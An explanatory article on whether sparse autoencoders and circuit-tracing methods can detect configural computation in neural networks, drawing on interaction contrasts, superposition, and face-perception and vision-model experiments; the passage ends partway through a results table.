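# Can sparse feature dictionaries capture configural computation in neural networks?

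## Parts, arrangements and sparse dictionaries

Configural computation produces a result that depends on how parts are arranged or combined, beyond what each part contributes separately. Part-based computation only adds up the parts' separate contributions. A spam filter that adds a fixed score for every suspicious word is part-based. A reader who can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" must be computing configurally, since the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. Psychologists devised experiments to test whether people see faces configurally. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, because the most widely used tools for explaining a network's inner workings describe its internal state as a sum of pieces.

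These tools are sparse autoencoders and the circuit-tracing methods that grew out of them. They represent a network's activity as a sum of pieces. This may make them poor at detecting arrangements, depending on what the pieces are and which part of the network did the combining.

### Measuring an interaction

The smallest case has two parts, A and B, each present or absent, and an output f that someone can measure in all four conditions.

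| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | f(0,0) | f(0,1) |
| **A present** | f(1,0) | f(1,1) |

If the parts contribute separately, adding A changes the output by the same amount whether or not B is there. The interaction contrast measures the departure from that rule:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between two parts, A and B, is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Examples of functions with an interaction are AND, which gives 1 only when both parts are present, and XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one is.

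| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 2A + 3B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Relations between parts fit the same table. Let A mean "the left shape is blue" and B mean "the right shape is blue", with red as the only other colour. The relation "the two shapes match in colour" then has the values 1, 0, 0, 1 and a contrast of 2, although knowing only one shape's colour gives no information about whether they match.

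The contrast depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the four values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so that A doubles the output and B triples it. The contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, but the contrast of their logarithms is 0, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The values 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 look very like an AND and have a contrast of 0.81, but their base-10 logarithms, −2, −1, −1 and 0, also have a contrast of 0. This matters for language models because researchers sometimes report a model's outputs as probabilities and sometimes as logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

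The interaction in an exact AND persists under any rescaling that preserves the order of values, because A has no effect without B and some effect with it, and such a rescaling keeps equal outputs equal and unequal outputs unequal. Measured zeros are rarely exact, though, and as the near-AND above shows, a small deviation can be enough for a logarithm to remove the interaction. XOR is more robust because A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, and no order-preserving rescaling can undo that reversal. When a study reports an interaction on only one scale, a reversal is therefore better evidence of configural computation than a joint effect that merely exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

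### Features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, its state is an activation vector, a list with one number for each artificial neuron or dimension. Interpreting neurons one at a time works poorly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have mostly turned instead to features, which are directions in the space of activation vectors that they take to represent one property of the input each, such as "this text is in French".

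In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption behind this as the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. They regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list nonlinear interactions between features among the counterexamples.

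Superposition is the further idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that projecting the activation vector onto one feature's direction returns that feature's value plus a bit of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If only a few features are active at a time, the total interference is small enough that the network can still function.

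Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. A decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder is right unless both features are present. In that case h is 0, the same as when neither is present, and the decoder misses both. If the features occur independently, each with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the decoder accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01.

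The four cases in this example are the four cells of the two-by-two table, and the lost cell is the one with both parts present. Shi and colleagues give a similar case with three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. Any one of them alone can be recovered perfectly, but when all three are equally active they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one with no active features. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and far milder interference, so these examples don't show that trained networks lose combinations in practice. Still, an average recovery score can be excellent even when recovery fails on exactly the inputs that matter for configural computation.

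Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the larger network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes a value for each unit of the dictionary, called a latent:

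zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction the latent reads from and cᵢ an offset that sets its threshold. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the value of its latent:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a sparsity penalty. In the classic version, the penalty is proportional to Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the summed size of all the contributions. The reconstruction error is the difference x − x̂.

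The sparsity penalty makes it possible for individual latents to be meaningful. Zhao explains that a dense code can be rotated without harming the reconstruction, so its coordinates need not have a stable meaning, whereas most rotations of a sparse code destroy its sparsity. Later designs mostly changed how the encoder enforces sparsity, for instance by keeping only the k largest values. The designs that Barez and colleagues recommend for everyday use all keep the linear decoder, though some experimental designs let the decoder multiply latents together.

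The method reached production models in 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized language model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Some latents were for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure and errors in code. Many are abstract, and it is hard to tell by looking whether "an error in code" is a part or an arrangement of parts, an ambiguity that recurs throughout the subject.

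### Transcoders, circuits and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a state of the network but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for one of the network's layers. In language models, that layer is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position in the text. The formulas have the same form as an SAE's, but the encoder reads the MLP's input and the decoder predicts its output, so the latents have to carry out the MLP's computation in a form that people can inspect. This assumes that a sparse sum approximates the MLP well. Barez and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail when a computation involves complex interactions between features, as the cases discussed here do.

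A circuit is a portion of a network's computation drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. An attribution graph is a circuit for one input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. The errors have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them. Each edge's value is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight. The values of the edges into a feature add up exactly to that feature's input, before the threshold that determines whether it is active. To make this sum exact, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention patterns, which move information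 between tokens, at their values for that prompt.

The graph is only as accurate as the replacement model it is built from. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. For the prompt under study, they add the errors back in, which makes the outputs match exactly. They note that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, and they test the graphs by perturbing features and checking whether the effects match what the graphs predict.

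### Why a linear decoder does not settle the matter

An SAE's decoder is additive in its latents, but a latent need not stand for a part. The decoder's output can therefore have a nonzero interaction contrast between parts, so additivity alone doesn't make SAEs blind to configural computation.

Suppose some earlier layer has computed r = A AND B and written the result along its own direction w, next to directions u and v for the parts. Let a and b be 1 or 0 according to whether A and B are present. The activation vector is then

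x = a u + b v + r w

Applying the interaction contrast to this vector cancels u and v and leaves w. The activation is configural in the parts, but a dictionary with the three directions u, v and w reproduces it without error. The latent for w is a conjunction feature, a single dictionary entry for a combination such as "blue square". A single entry can likewise represent XOR, "the two shapes match", or any other relation, however complex, provided that the network has computed it and written it along a direction. The nonlinear computation happens earlier in the network, so the decoder only has to add the corresponding direction.

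Conjunction features can require many dictionary entries. A thousand parts make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Distinguishing "A above B" from "B above A" doubles that to 999,000, and there are about 166 million unordered triples. The unordered pairs of roughly 8,200 parts would fill the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, leaving no room for the parts themselves. These counts are a worst case, because a dictionary needs entries only for the combinations that occur and that the network computes, and nobody knows how many those are. Even so, conjunction features will probably work best for frequent combinations and worst for rare or new ones.

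Networks also face more combinations than they have units, but unlike dictionaries, they can compute combinations without giving each one its own unit. The theoretical paper *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) introduced the "universal AND" problem, in which a layer must compute the AND of every pair of its inputs at once. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on this problem, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron received every input, rather than being assigned to particular pairs, and its weights took one of two values, one positive and one negative, in no discernible pattern. For any given pair, the neurons fall into four classes: positive on both inputs (A), negative on both (C), and the two mixed classes (B1 and B2). Leaving aside noise from the other inputs,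 the sum A + C − B1 − B2 is proportional to the AND of the pair. These signs match those of the interaction contrast, so the readout in effect takes a contrast across neurons.

When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the networks began to learn poorer solutions. One of these approximated AND for each pair as 0.4 × (first input + second input), which is purely part-based and has a contrast of zero. A network trained on a configural task can therefore learn a part-based approximation, and an explanation that shows only parts would then be correct.

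Newgas's circuit also shows why storing the result of a conjunction differs from computing it. Shi and colleagues review a proof that quantifies the difference for certain families of tasks. A layer can store n yes-or-no features in a number of dimensions that grows like log n, if only a few are active at once. But a network of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any requested ordering of n pairwise ANDs needs a width that grows at least like √(n log n). A dictionary trained on stored results reflects the storage, which takes fewer dimensions than the computation.

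The opposite error is to find a conjunction that the network never computed. An SAE can make this error because its encoder has its own nonlinearity, which lets a latent compute the AND of two parts. Suppose an activation is purely part-based, x = a u + b v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors and a and b are each 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each part. Another dictionary has three latents: ReLU(a − b) with direction u for "A alone", ReLU(b − a) with direction v for "B alone", and ReLU(a + b − 1) with direction u + v for "both together". Both dictionaries reconstruct all four cases perfectly. When both parts are present, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the obvious dictionary but only √2, about 1.41, for the other, because u + v has length √2. The penalties are equal in the remaining cases. Training on this objective therefore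 favors the dictionary with the spurious conjunction.

The effect appears in actual training runs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used a toy setting with four true features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latents for the two became mixed, because activating one latent instead of two is sparser and does not worsen reconstruction. *MetaSAEs* (2026) also attributes blended latents to the lack of a term in the objective that penalizes blending, and adds one. Zhao notes that no objective based on reconstruction can separate two features that always occur together.

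When matched inputs are available, one can check a suspicious conjunction latent by computing the contrast on the raw activation vectors for the four cells, without using an SAE. The contrast is zero for the part-based activation and w for the one that contains r. A contrast well away from zero does not prove that the network uses the conjunction. Shi and colleagues describe a result that suitable random one-layer networks, without training, already make the AND of every pair of inputs approximately readable by a linear map. Some interaction is therefore a by-product of nonlinear neurons. Showing that a later layer relies on the interaction requires intervening on it and seeing the behaviour change.

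### Three questions for every case

The question of whether a dictionary captures a computation needs to be divided into more specific ones. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can find a trace of it" to "the account predicts what happens under conditions it was not fitted to". They stress that success on one level need not carry over to another. For example, a substitute can preserve a network's behaviour without reproducing its computation. For configural computation, three questions distinguish most cases.

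To test whether the code contains the result of a relation, one can compare the latents on two inputs that differ only in how their parts combine, such as a blue square with a red circle and a red square with a blue circle. If the latents take the same values on both, the code has lost the relation, and any remaining information about it would be in the reconstruction error. If they differ, the code contains the result in some form, perhaps as a conjunction feature for "blue square" or spread over many latents.

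A conjunction feature is one entry in a list. The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found is number 31,164,353, an index unrelated to bridges or San Francisco. Similarly, an entry for "blue square" need not be connected to the entries for "blue" and "square", or to the entry for "blue triangle", with which it shares a part. Finding the entry shows that the network distinguishes blue squares, but not how the network would treat a combination missing from the SAE's training data, or how editing "blue" would affect "blue square". Shi and colleagues' levels do not cover whether a conjunction is tied to its parts, although this is where a list of conjunctions differs most from a representation of structure.

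An SAE trained at one layer cannot show the step that computed a configural feature, because it is trained only on the activations that result. Transcoders and attribution graphs are meant to show that step, but a graph for a single prompt can leave it ambiguous. Suppose a feature receives an edge of strength 1 from "blue" and another of strength 1 from "square". It computes AND if its threshold is 1.5 and OR if its threshold is 0.5. On a prompt that contains a blue square, both versions produce the same attribution graph, with the same nodes, the same edges and a total input of 2. They differ in the threshold, which the edges do not show, and in how the feature responds to inputs that are only blue or only square, which this graph does not cover.

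## How face perception experiments separate parts from wholes

Psychologists who study face perception change a face in one respect, keep the rest the same, and measure how many mistakes people make or how long they take to answer. They rely entirely on such comparisons because they cannot observe the features a person represents internally. Three comparisons are standard: turning the face upside down, showing a part with and without the rest of the face, and joining the halves of two different faces.

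"Configural" has several meanings in this research. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "Holistic," "Configural," and "Relational"*, distinguish two kinds of spatial information. The first-order configuration is the layout that all faces share, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth, and it helps people detect that something is a face. The second-order configuration is the exact spacing, such as the distance between the eyes, and it helps people tell faces apart. Other researchers use "configural" for the process of integrating the parts into one percept, which is more often called holistic processing.

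Sensitivity to spacing does not require configural computation, because part-based computation can produce it. The distance between the eyes is one eye's position minus the other's, so each eye contributes separately. An interaction arises only if, say, the effect of a wide gap between the eyes depends on the length of the nose below. Features and spacing are also hard to vary separately, because a wider mouth ends closer to the edge of the face. The review *The Composite Face Illusion* (Murphy, Gray and Cook, 2017) describes a continuing disagreement over whether anyone can change the shape of a feature without changing the distances around it.

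### Turning the face upside down

Yin ran the original inversion experiment in 1969. According to *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception*, his participants did better with upright faces than with inverted ones, while inversion made little difference for houses and aeroplanes. Later researchers found that inversion makes objects harder to recognise too, though usually by less than faces.

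Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026, *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*) replicated this effect and the two others with 202 young adults in Britain and Malaysia. In their inversion task, participants saw a face from the front for 400 milliseconds and then picked the same person out of three faces in partial profile. They chose correctly on 78.6% of upright trials and 53.6% of inverted trials, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

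Rotating a picture of a face preserves every part, every distance and the overall contrast, so missing information cannot explain the drop in recognition. The comparison with houses and aeroplanes makes a general difficulty with upside-down things an unlikely explanation. Neither control shows that the lost ability is integration, because rotation also makes each eye and each mouth unfamiliar. Leong and colleagues cite experiments in which inverting isolated facial parts did not impair their recognition, which favours integration. Piepers and Robbins still count inversion as only an indirect measure, because it affects both faces and objects, though to different degrees. Yin's comparison yields an interaction contrast between orientation and type of object, but it does not test for an interaction between two parts of a face.

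The Thatcher illusion combines inversion with a change to the parts. Experimenters turn the eyes and mouth in a portrait upside down. The result looks grotesque when the portrait is upright, but people usually notice nothing odd when the whole picture is upside down. Richler, Palmeri and Gauthier (2012), in *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing*, point out that the illusion is not exceptionally large for faces compared with similar effects for many other kinds of object.

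### A nose alone and a nose in a face

Tanaka and Farah (1993) introduced the part-whole task in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*. Twenty students learned the names of six computer-generated faces. The faces had the same outline, and each combined one of three pairs of eyes, one of three noses and one of three mouths. Each variant appeared in two faces, so no single part was enough to identify a face.

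In the test, students sometimes saw two isolated noses and had to choose Larry's. At other times they saw two complete faces, identical except for the nose, and had to choose Larry. In both cases, only the nose distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. Two further experiments, each with twenty more students, replaced the first experiment's scrambled faces, one with inverted faces and the other with houses.

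| Stimuli | Part alone | Part in the whole | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact faces | 62% | 73% | +11 |
| Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% | −7 |
| Upright faces | 65% | 74% | +9 |
| Inverted faces | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| Faces | 65% | 77% | +12 |
| Houses | 81% | 79% | −2 |

Scrambled faces contain the same parts in the wrong places and do not produce the gain in part recognition that intact upright faces do, so the presence of other familiar parts does not explain the gain. Inverted faces do not produce it either, although they keep the layout and the distances, so the picture's geometry alone does not explain it. Houses, with a door and windows in place of mouth, nose and eyes, also do not produce it, which makes it unlikely that any coherent upright object would.

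Subtracting the control's gain from the gain for faces gives contrasts of 18, 8 and 14 percentage points. The last is the least secure, because people already recognised 81% of the isolated house parts and had less room to improve. Tanaka and Farah acknowledge that house parts and face parts are hard to match for difficulty, and they rely on the first two experiments, where the parts were the same. Context seemed to help people recognise parts of intact faces but hurt their recognition of parts of scrambled faces. No change of scale could remove such a reversal, but the drop from 71% to 64% for scrambled faces was not statistically reliable.

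Tanaka and Farah reasoned that if people stored a face's nose as a separate item in memory, they should recognise the nose fairly well on its own. They concluded that people represent faces more as wholes, "without an internal part structure", than they do other things. The difference can only be one of degree, because students still identified isolated parts on 62% to 65% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Piepers and Robbins reject the extreme view that a face is represented as a single template that cannot be broken down, partly because a person would need a new template of each acquaintance for every expression, viewpoint and hairstyle. They favour a model in which holistic and part-based processing run in parallel.

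The gain could also arise because people often remember better when the test resembles the conditions in which they learned, and Tanaka and Farah's students had learned whole faces. Leong and colleagues describe an experiment by Leder and Carbon in which people learned isolated parts and then recognised them less well inside a whole face. However, students also learned inverted faces and houses as wholes and showed no gain for them, which counts against this explanation for the original results. Later studies that omit these controls cannot rule it out.

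### Halves of two faces

Young, Hellawell and Hay introduced the composite task in *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (1987). They joined the top half of one familiar person's photograph to the bottom half of another's. When the halves were aligned, the picture looked like a third person, and participants took longer to name the person in the top half than when the halves were offset sideways. The interference disappeared when the pictures were upside down.

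Naming works only for faces that people already know, so most later experimenters show two composites and ask whether the top halves are the same. Leong and colleagues showed each composite for 200 milliseconds, with half a second between them. On the key trials, the tops were identical and the bottoms differed. People correctly answered "same" on 81.0% of these trials when the halves were misaligned and on 74.2% when they were aligned.

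The composite effect impairs performance, unlike the gain in the part-whole task, so a person who did not fuse the halves should do better. Murphy and colleagues report this result in twelve people whose cataracts had deprived them of vision for their first three to six months. When tested years later, they showed little or no composite effect and outperformed the control group on aligned faces.

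Misaligned composites contain both halves, so the mere presence of a distracting face does not explain the effect. But misalignment also breaks the outline, and a continuous outline might by itself make it hard to attend to one half. Inverted composites keep the outline intact, so if alignment does not impair performance when the faces are upside down, the outline cannot be responsible.

### Disagreements about the composite task

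In the version just described, the bottom halves always differ. Supporters of the "complete" design add trials in which the bottom halves are the same, making four kinds of trial.

| | Bottoms same | Bottoms different |
|---|---|---|
| **Tops same** | Congruent | Incongruent |
| **Tops different** | Incongruent | Congruent |

The original, "partial" design uses only the right-hand column and calculates the effect from its upper cell. Critics object that this score mixes perception with a person's general tendency to answer "same". Richler and colleagues report that misleading participants about how many trials were "same" changed the effect in the partial design, although this misinformation should not have changed how the faces looked. In the complete design, researchers instead calculate how much better people do on congruent trials than on incongruent trials, and subtract the same difference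 for misaligned faces.

The complete design also has a weakness. If the bottom halves differ, a person may be inclined to answer "different" even without fusing the halves, and this conflict between answers would also produce an advantage for congruent trials. Murphy and colleagues note that experimenters using the complete design have found composite effects for Chinese characters in people who could not read them. In a meta-analysis, Richler and Gauthier found no correlation between the effects from the two designs, even though one design's trials are a subset of the other's.

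Researchers disagree just as much about whether these experiments need upside-down faces. McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, compare visual attention to a spotlight that people can narrow or widen. Someone who keeps the spotlight wide will take in more of the bottom half of a face when it sits directly under the top half, and so will make more errors on aligned faces even without fusing the halves. The same should happen with inverted faces. In five experiments, they found that inverted faces sometimes produced large composite effects, depending on a complicated set of factors that they could not fully work out. A sixth experiment produced a false part-whole effect for inverted faces, which they attributed to the match between learning and test. They conclude that an effect for upright faces is a pure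 measure of holistic processing only if the same procedure gives no effect for inverted ones.

Richler and colleagues dispute the idea that only upright faces are processed holistically. They define holistic processing as a failure to ignore part of a face, and by that measure inverted faces show it too, though the two orientations differ in degree depending on viewing time. McKone and colleagues define it as a perceptual fusion, and none of the classic illusions appears when faces are upside down. An effect for inverted faces in the composite task therefore counts as holistic processing under the first definition but as contamination under the second, so more data from that task alone will not resolve the disagreement.

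### Whether the three tests measure one thing

Rezlescu, Susilo and colleagues (2017) tested 282 people and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.28 among the inversion, part-whole and composite effects (*The Inversion, Part-Whole, and Composite Effects Reflect Distinct Perceptual Mechanisms*). If a single holistic process produced all three, we might expect people with a large inversion effect to have large part-whole and composite effects too. Scores on a separate face perception test correlated at 0.42 with the inversion effect, 0.25 with the part-whole effect and 0.04 with the composite effect.

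Leong and colleagues found much the same nine years later, using a test of face memory:

| | Part-whole | Composite | Face memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inversion** | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| **Part-whole** | | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| **Composite** | | | 0.08 |

Noise explains some of this. Each effect is a difference between two imperfect scores, and Leong and colleagues calculated reliabilities of about 0.42 to 0.68 for the effects. The highest correlation that can be expected between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for inversion and composite effects is about 0.50 in the British group and 0.67 in the Malaysian group. A correlation of 0.01 is so far below these limits that a strong underlying relationship is unlikely.

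The same people can also show an inversion effect without a composite effect. In *A featural account for own-face processing?*, Lee, Janssen and Estudillo (2022) had 50 participants identify their own face, a friend's and a stranger's. Inversion impaired identification of all three, but alignment with another person's bottom half affected identification only for the friend and the stranger. Inversion must therefore disrupt something besides what the composite task measures. In a review, Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) concluded that holistic processing is real but probably does not rely on a single, unified template.

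Part of the discrepancy may arise because the rest of the face helps in the part-whole task but hurts in the partial composite task. *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2024) measures the two effects separately within one procedure, the complete composite task. Facilitation is the advantage of aligned over misaligned faces on congruent trials, and interference is the disadvantage of aligned faces on incongruent trials. If both came from the same process, anything that strengthened one should strengthen the other. Jin and colleagues varied whether people judged the top or the bottom half, and how often they had to judge each. The two effects responded differently to these changes, which suggests that they are at least partly independent.

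Other explanations don't require a second perceptual process. Leong and colleagues point out that the right answer was always on the screen in their inversion, part-whole and memory tests, whereas the composite task includes trials with no match, so people may use a different strategy. They also mention that almost every adult may have reached a ceiling on whatever the composite task measures. In that case, the remaining differences between people would be uninformative, and the tasks could share a mechanism even if their scores were uncorrelated.

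### The same effects without faces

For decades, researchers debated whether these effects are specific to faces or occur for any category in which a person is an expert. Complete-design experiments have found composite effects for cars, chess boards and artificial objects that people had trained on, while a partial-design study of dog experts found none for dogs. *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a third possibility, that the effects arise whenever a task forces people to use configuration.

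The images were pentagons containing a few typographic symbols. In the main configural task, the same three symbols were always at the top, lower left and lower right, and only two distances varied. The top symbol was either near the centre or far from it, and the lower two were either close together or far apart. An image belonged to group 1 if both distances were short or both were long, and to group 2 otherwise. This is an XOR rule, so neither distance alone gives any information about the group. In the control task, the positions did not matter. One pair of symbols marked group 1, another pair marked group 2, and each image also contained one distractor from the opposite pair.

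Twenty people learned both tasks, with 300 practice trials each, and then saw the images inverted, misaligned, reduced to a part, or with one symbol replaced to form a "composite". All four changes slowed their responses compared with the end of training in the configural task, but none did in the control task. Accuracy at the end of training was similar in the two tasks (95.5% and 97.2%), so a difference in difficulty probably does not explain the result. Practice took about half an hour in total, so the effects do not require long experience.

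A second experiment replaced distances with order. Three symbols can fill three places in six arrangements, and the experiment split these evenly into two groups so that each symbol appeared equally often in each place in both groups. The only split that does this puts the clockwise orders in one group and the anticlockwise orders in the other. All four changes again slowed people down. The slowing therefore does not require exact spacing, although it may matter for faces in particular. In a separate online sample of 65 people, the effects from the distance task correlated with face memory at 0.30 to 0.37, but those from the order task did not correlate with it.

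These experiments come closer to configural computation than any of the face tasks, because no sum of separate scores for the parts can solve either configural task. Such a sum can solve the control task. If each of the two group 1 symbols scores +1 and each of the others −1, every group 1 image totals +1 and every group 2 image totals −1. The configural and control tasks therefore differ both in whether they depend on spatial relations or symbol identity and in whether they require an interaction or only a sum. A control with an XOR rule on the symbols' identities would show which difference matters.

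The individual tests have weaknesses too. Inversion slowed people in both the distance task and its control, with no reliable difference between them. In the distance task's composite test, Zeng and colleagues replaced the lower right symbol and randomised its position. This destroyed one of the two distances the rule depends on, whereas a face composite leaves the top half complete. Some of the slowing may therefore come from lost information rather than the fusion that a face composite would produce. Convolutional networks that the researchers trained on the same images showed broadly similar effects.

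### One parameter that produces all three effects

In *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, Tan and Poggio (2014) instead studied a model whose mechanism they knew. They used HMAX, a simple four-layer model of the visual system. The first two layers detect edges at various orientations and scales. Each unit in the third layer stores a template, which is the set of edge responses to a random patch of a training face, and responds more strongly the better a new image matches it. The fourth layer pools each template's responses over all positions and sizes.

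Tan and Poggio varied only the size of the templates. A whole face measured 17 by 22 grid units. Small templates covered 4 by 4 units, roughly an eye or a nose. Large ones covered 12 by 12, which included several parts but only about 39% of the whole face.

To simulate the composite task, the bottom halves of the faces were dimmed to a tenth of their brightness, which mimicked attention to the top. The model answered "same" if its responses to two composites were similar enough. With large templates, it made more errors on aligned faces than on misaligned ones. Small templates did not produce this effect, and neither size produced it for inverted faces. The small templates together covered the entire face, so incomplete coverage does not explain why they failed to produce the effect. Each large template produced it on its own.

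The other two effects also depended on template size. Inversion made the model's responses to different faces more similar, especially with large templates. In the part-whole task, both versions recognised eyes better within a face than alone, but the advantage was greater with large templates. The composite effect, by contrast, appeared only with large templates.

In Tan and Poggio's model, holism comes in degrees and results from units that respond to more than one part. They conclude that nothing about the processing is qualitatively "whole". If people differed mainly in template size, however, the three effects should be strongly correlated across people, and the correlations that Rezlescu and colleagues found are too weak for that. Template size could still contribute to the effects in everyone without being the main source of differences between people.

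Other mechanisms would also work. Richler and colleagues note that models with face-like templates and models with separate dimensions for each part can both reproduce behaviour in the composite task. Murphy and colleagues discuss another candidate, principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each face as a weighted sum of whole-face patterns learned from photographs. Because happy eyes usually come with a happy mouth, these patterns represent happy eyes above an angry mouth poorly.

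This matters for configural computation because one half of a face can change how a model represents the other without any interaction between them. Let t describe the top half and b the bottom half, each either 1 (happy) or −1 (angry). Suppose the model has learned only one pattern, in which both halves change together, so it represents each half as the average, (t + b)/2. A happy top is then represented as 1 above a happy bottom but as 0 above an angry one. This resembles the composite illusion, yet the interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0, because changing b has the same effect whatever the value of t.

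Holistic processing, in the sense that one part changes how another is seen, can therefore come from a purely part-based computation. This account must still explain why misalignment and inversion weaken the effect, perhaps because a shifted or rotated half no longer fits the learned patterns. Gold and colleagues, whose experiment Richler and colleagues discuss, tested more directly whether people are more sensitive to a whole face than its parts would predict. They divided people's sensitivity to the whole face by the sum of their sensitivities to its parts, and the ratio did not exceed 1.

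Distinguishing between these mechanisms requires measurements inside the system. Tan and Poggio predict that neurons with large templates will be found in the macaque counterpart of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, but not in the counterpart of the occipital face area. Recordings could also distinguish their model from PCA, because a PCA pattern extends over the whole face, while their large templates cover well under half of it.

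## Vision networks that recognise objects and faces by arrangement

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, block a connection and run the same image again. But a sparse dictionary can only capture configural computation that the network performs, and early tests suggested that vision networks performed little of it.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) examines convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and combine the results over several layers. It concludes that networks trained to name objects detect short stretches of outline but not how those stretches fit together, and "do not appear to represent global shape at all".

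In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested networks with figures they called Frankensteins, made by cutting a silhouette across the middle, flipping the bottom half from left to right and rejoining the halves. This preserves most of the local outline but disrupts the overall shape. The networks were insensitive to the change, which York University announced as evidence that such networks do not see objects the way humans do. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like did not produce configural processing either. Elder speculated that networks would have to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

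The Frankenstein test also has weaknesses. Flipping half of a symmetric silhouette changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. Later researchers raised both objections and built a test that keeps the local content of an image fixed, including its texture.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant. The researchers made the images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the model computed two corrections, one to make the first arrangement look more like the first animal and one to make the second arrangement look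 more like the second. The program then rearranged the pieces of the second correction to match the first arrangement and combined the two corrections. All the prompts specified the same black paint on a grey background, so that texture would not reveal the animal.

The set has nine animals and 72 pairs. A model's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both images correctly. A model that guessed independently at random on each image would score 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 on average, or about 1.2%.

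Doshi and colleagues scored 86 pretrained models. The table compares some of these models' scores with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labels | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Labels | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
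| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervised | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |

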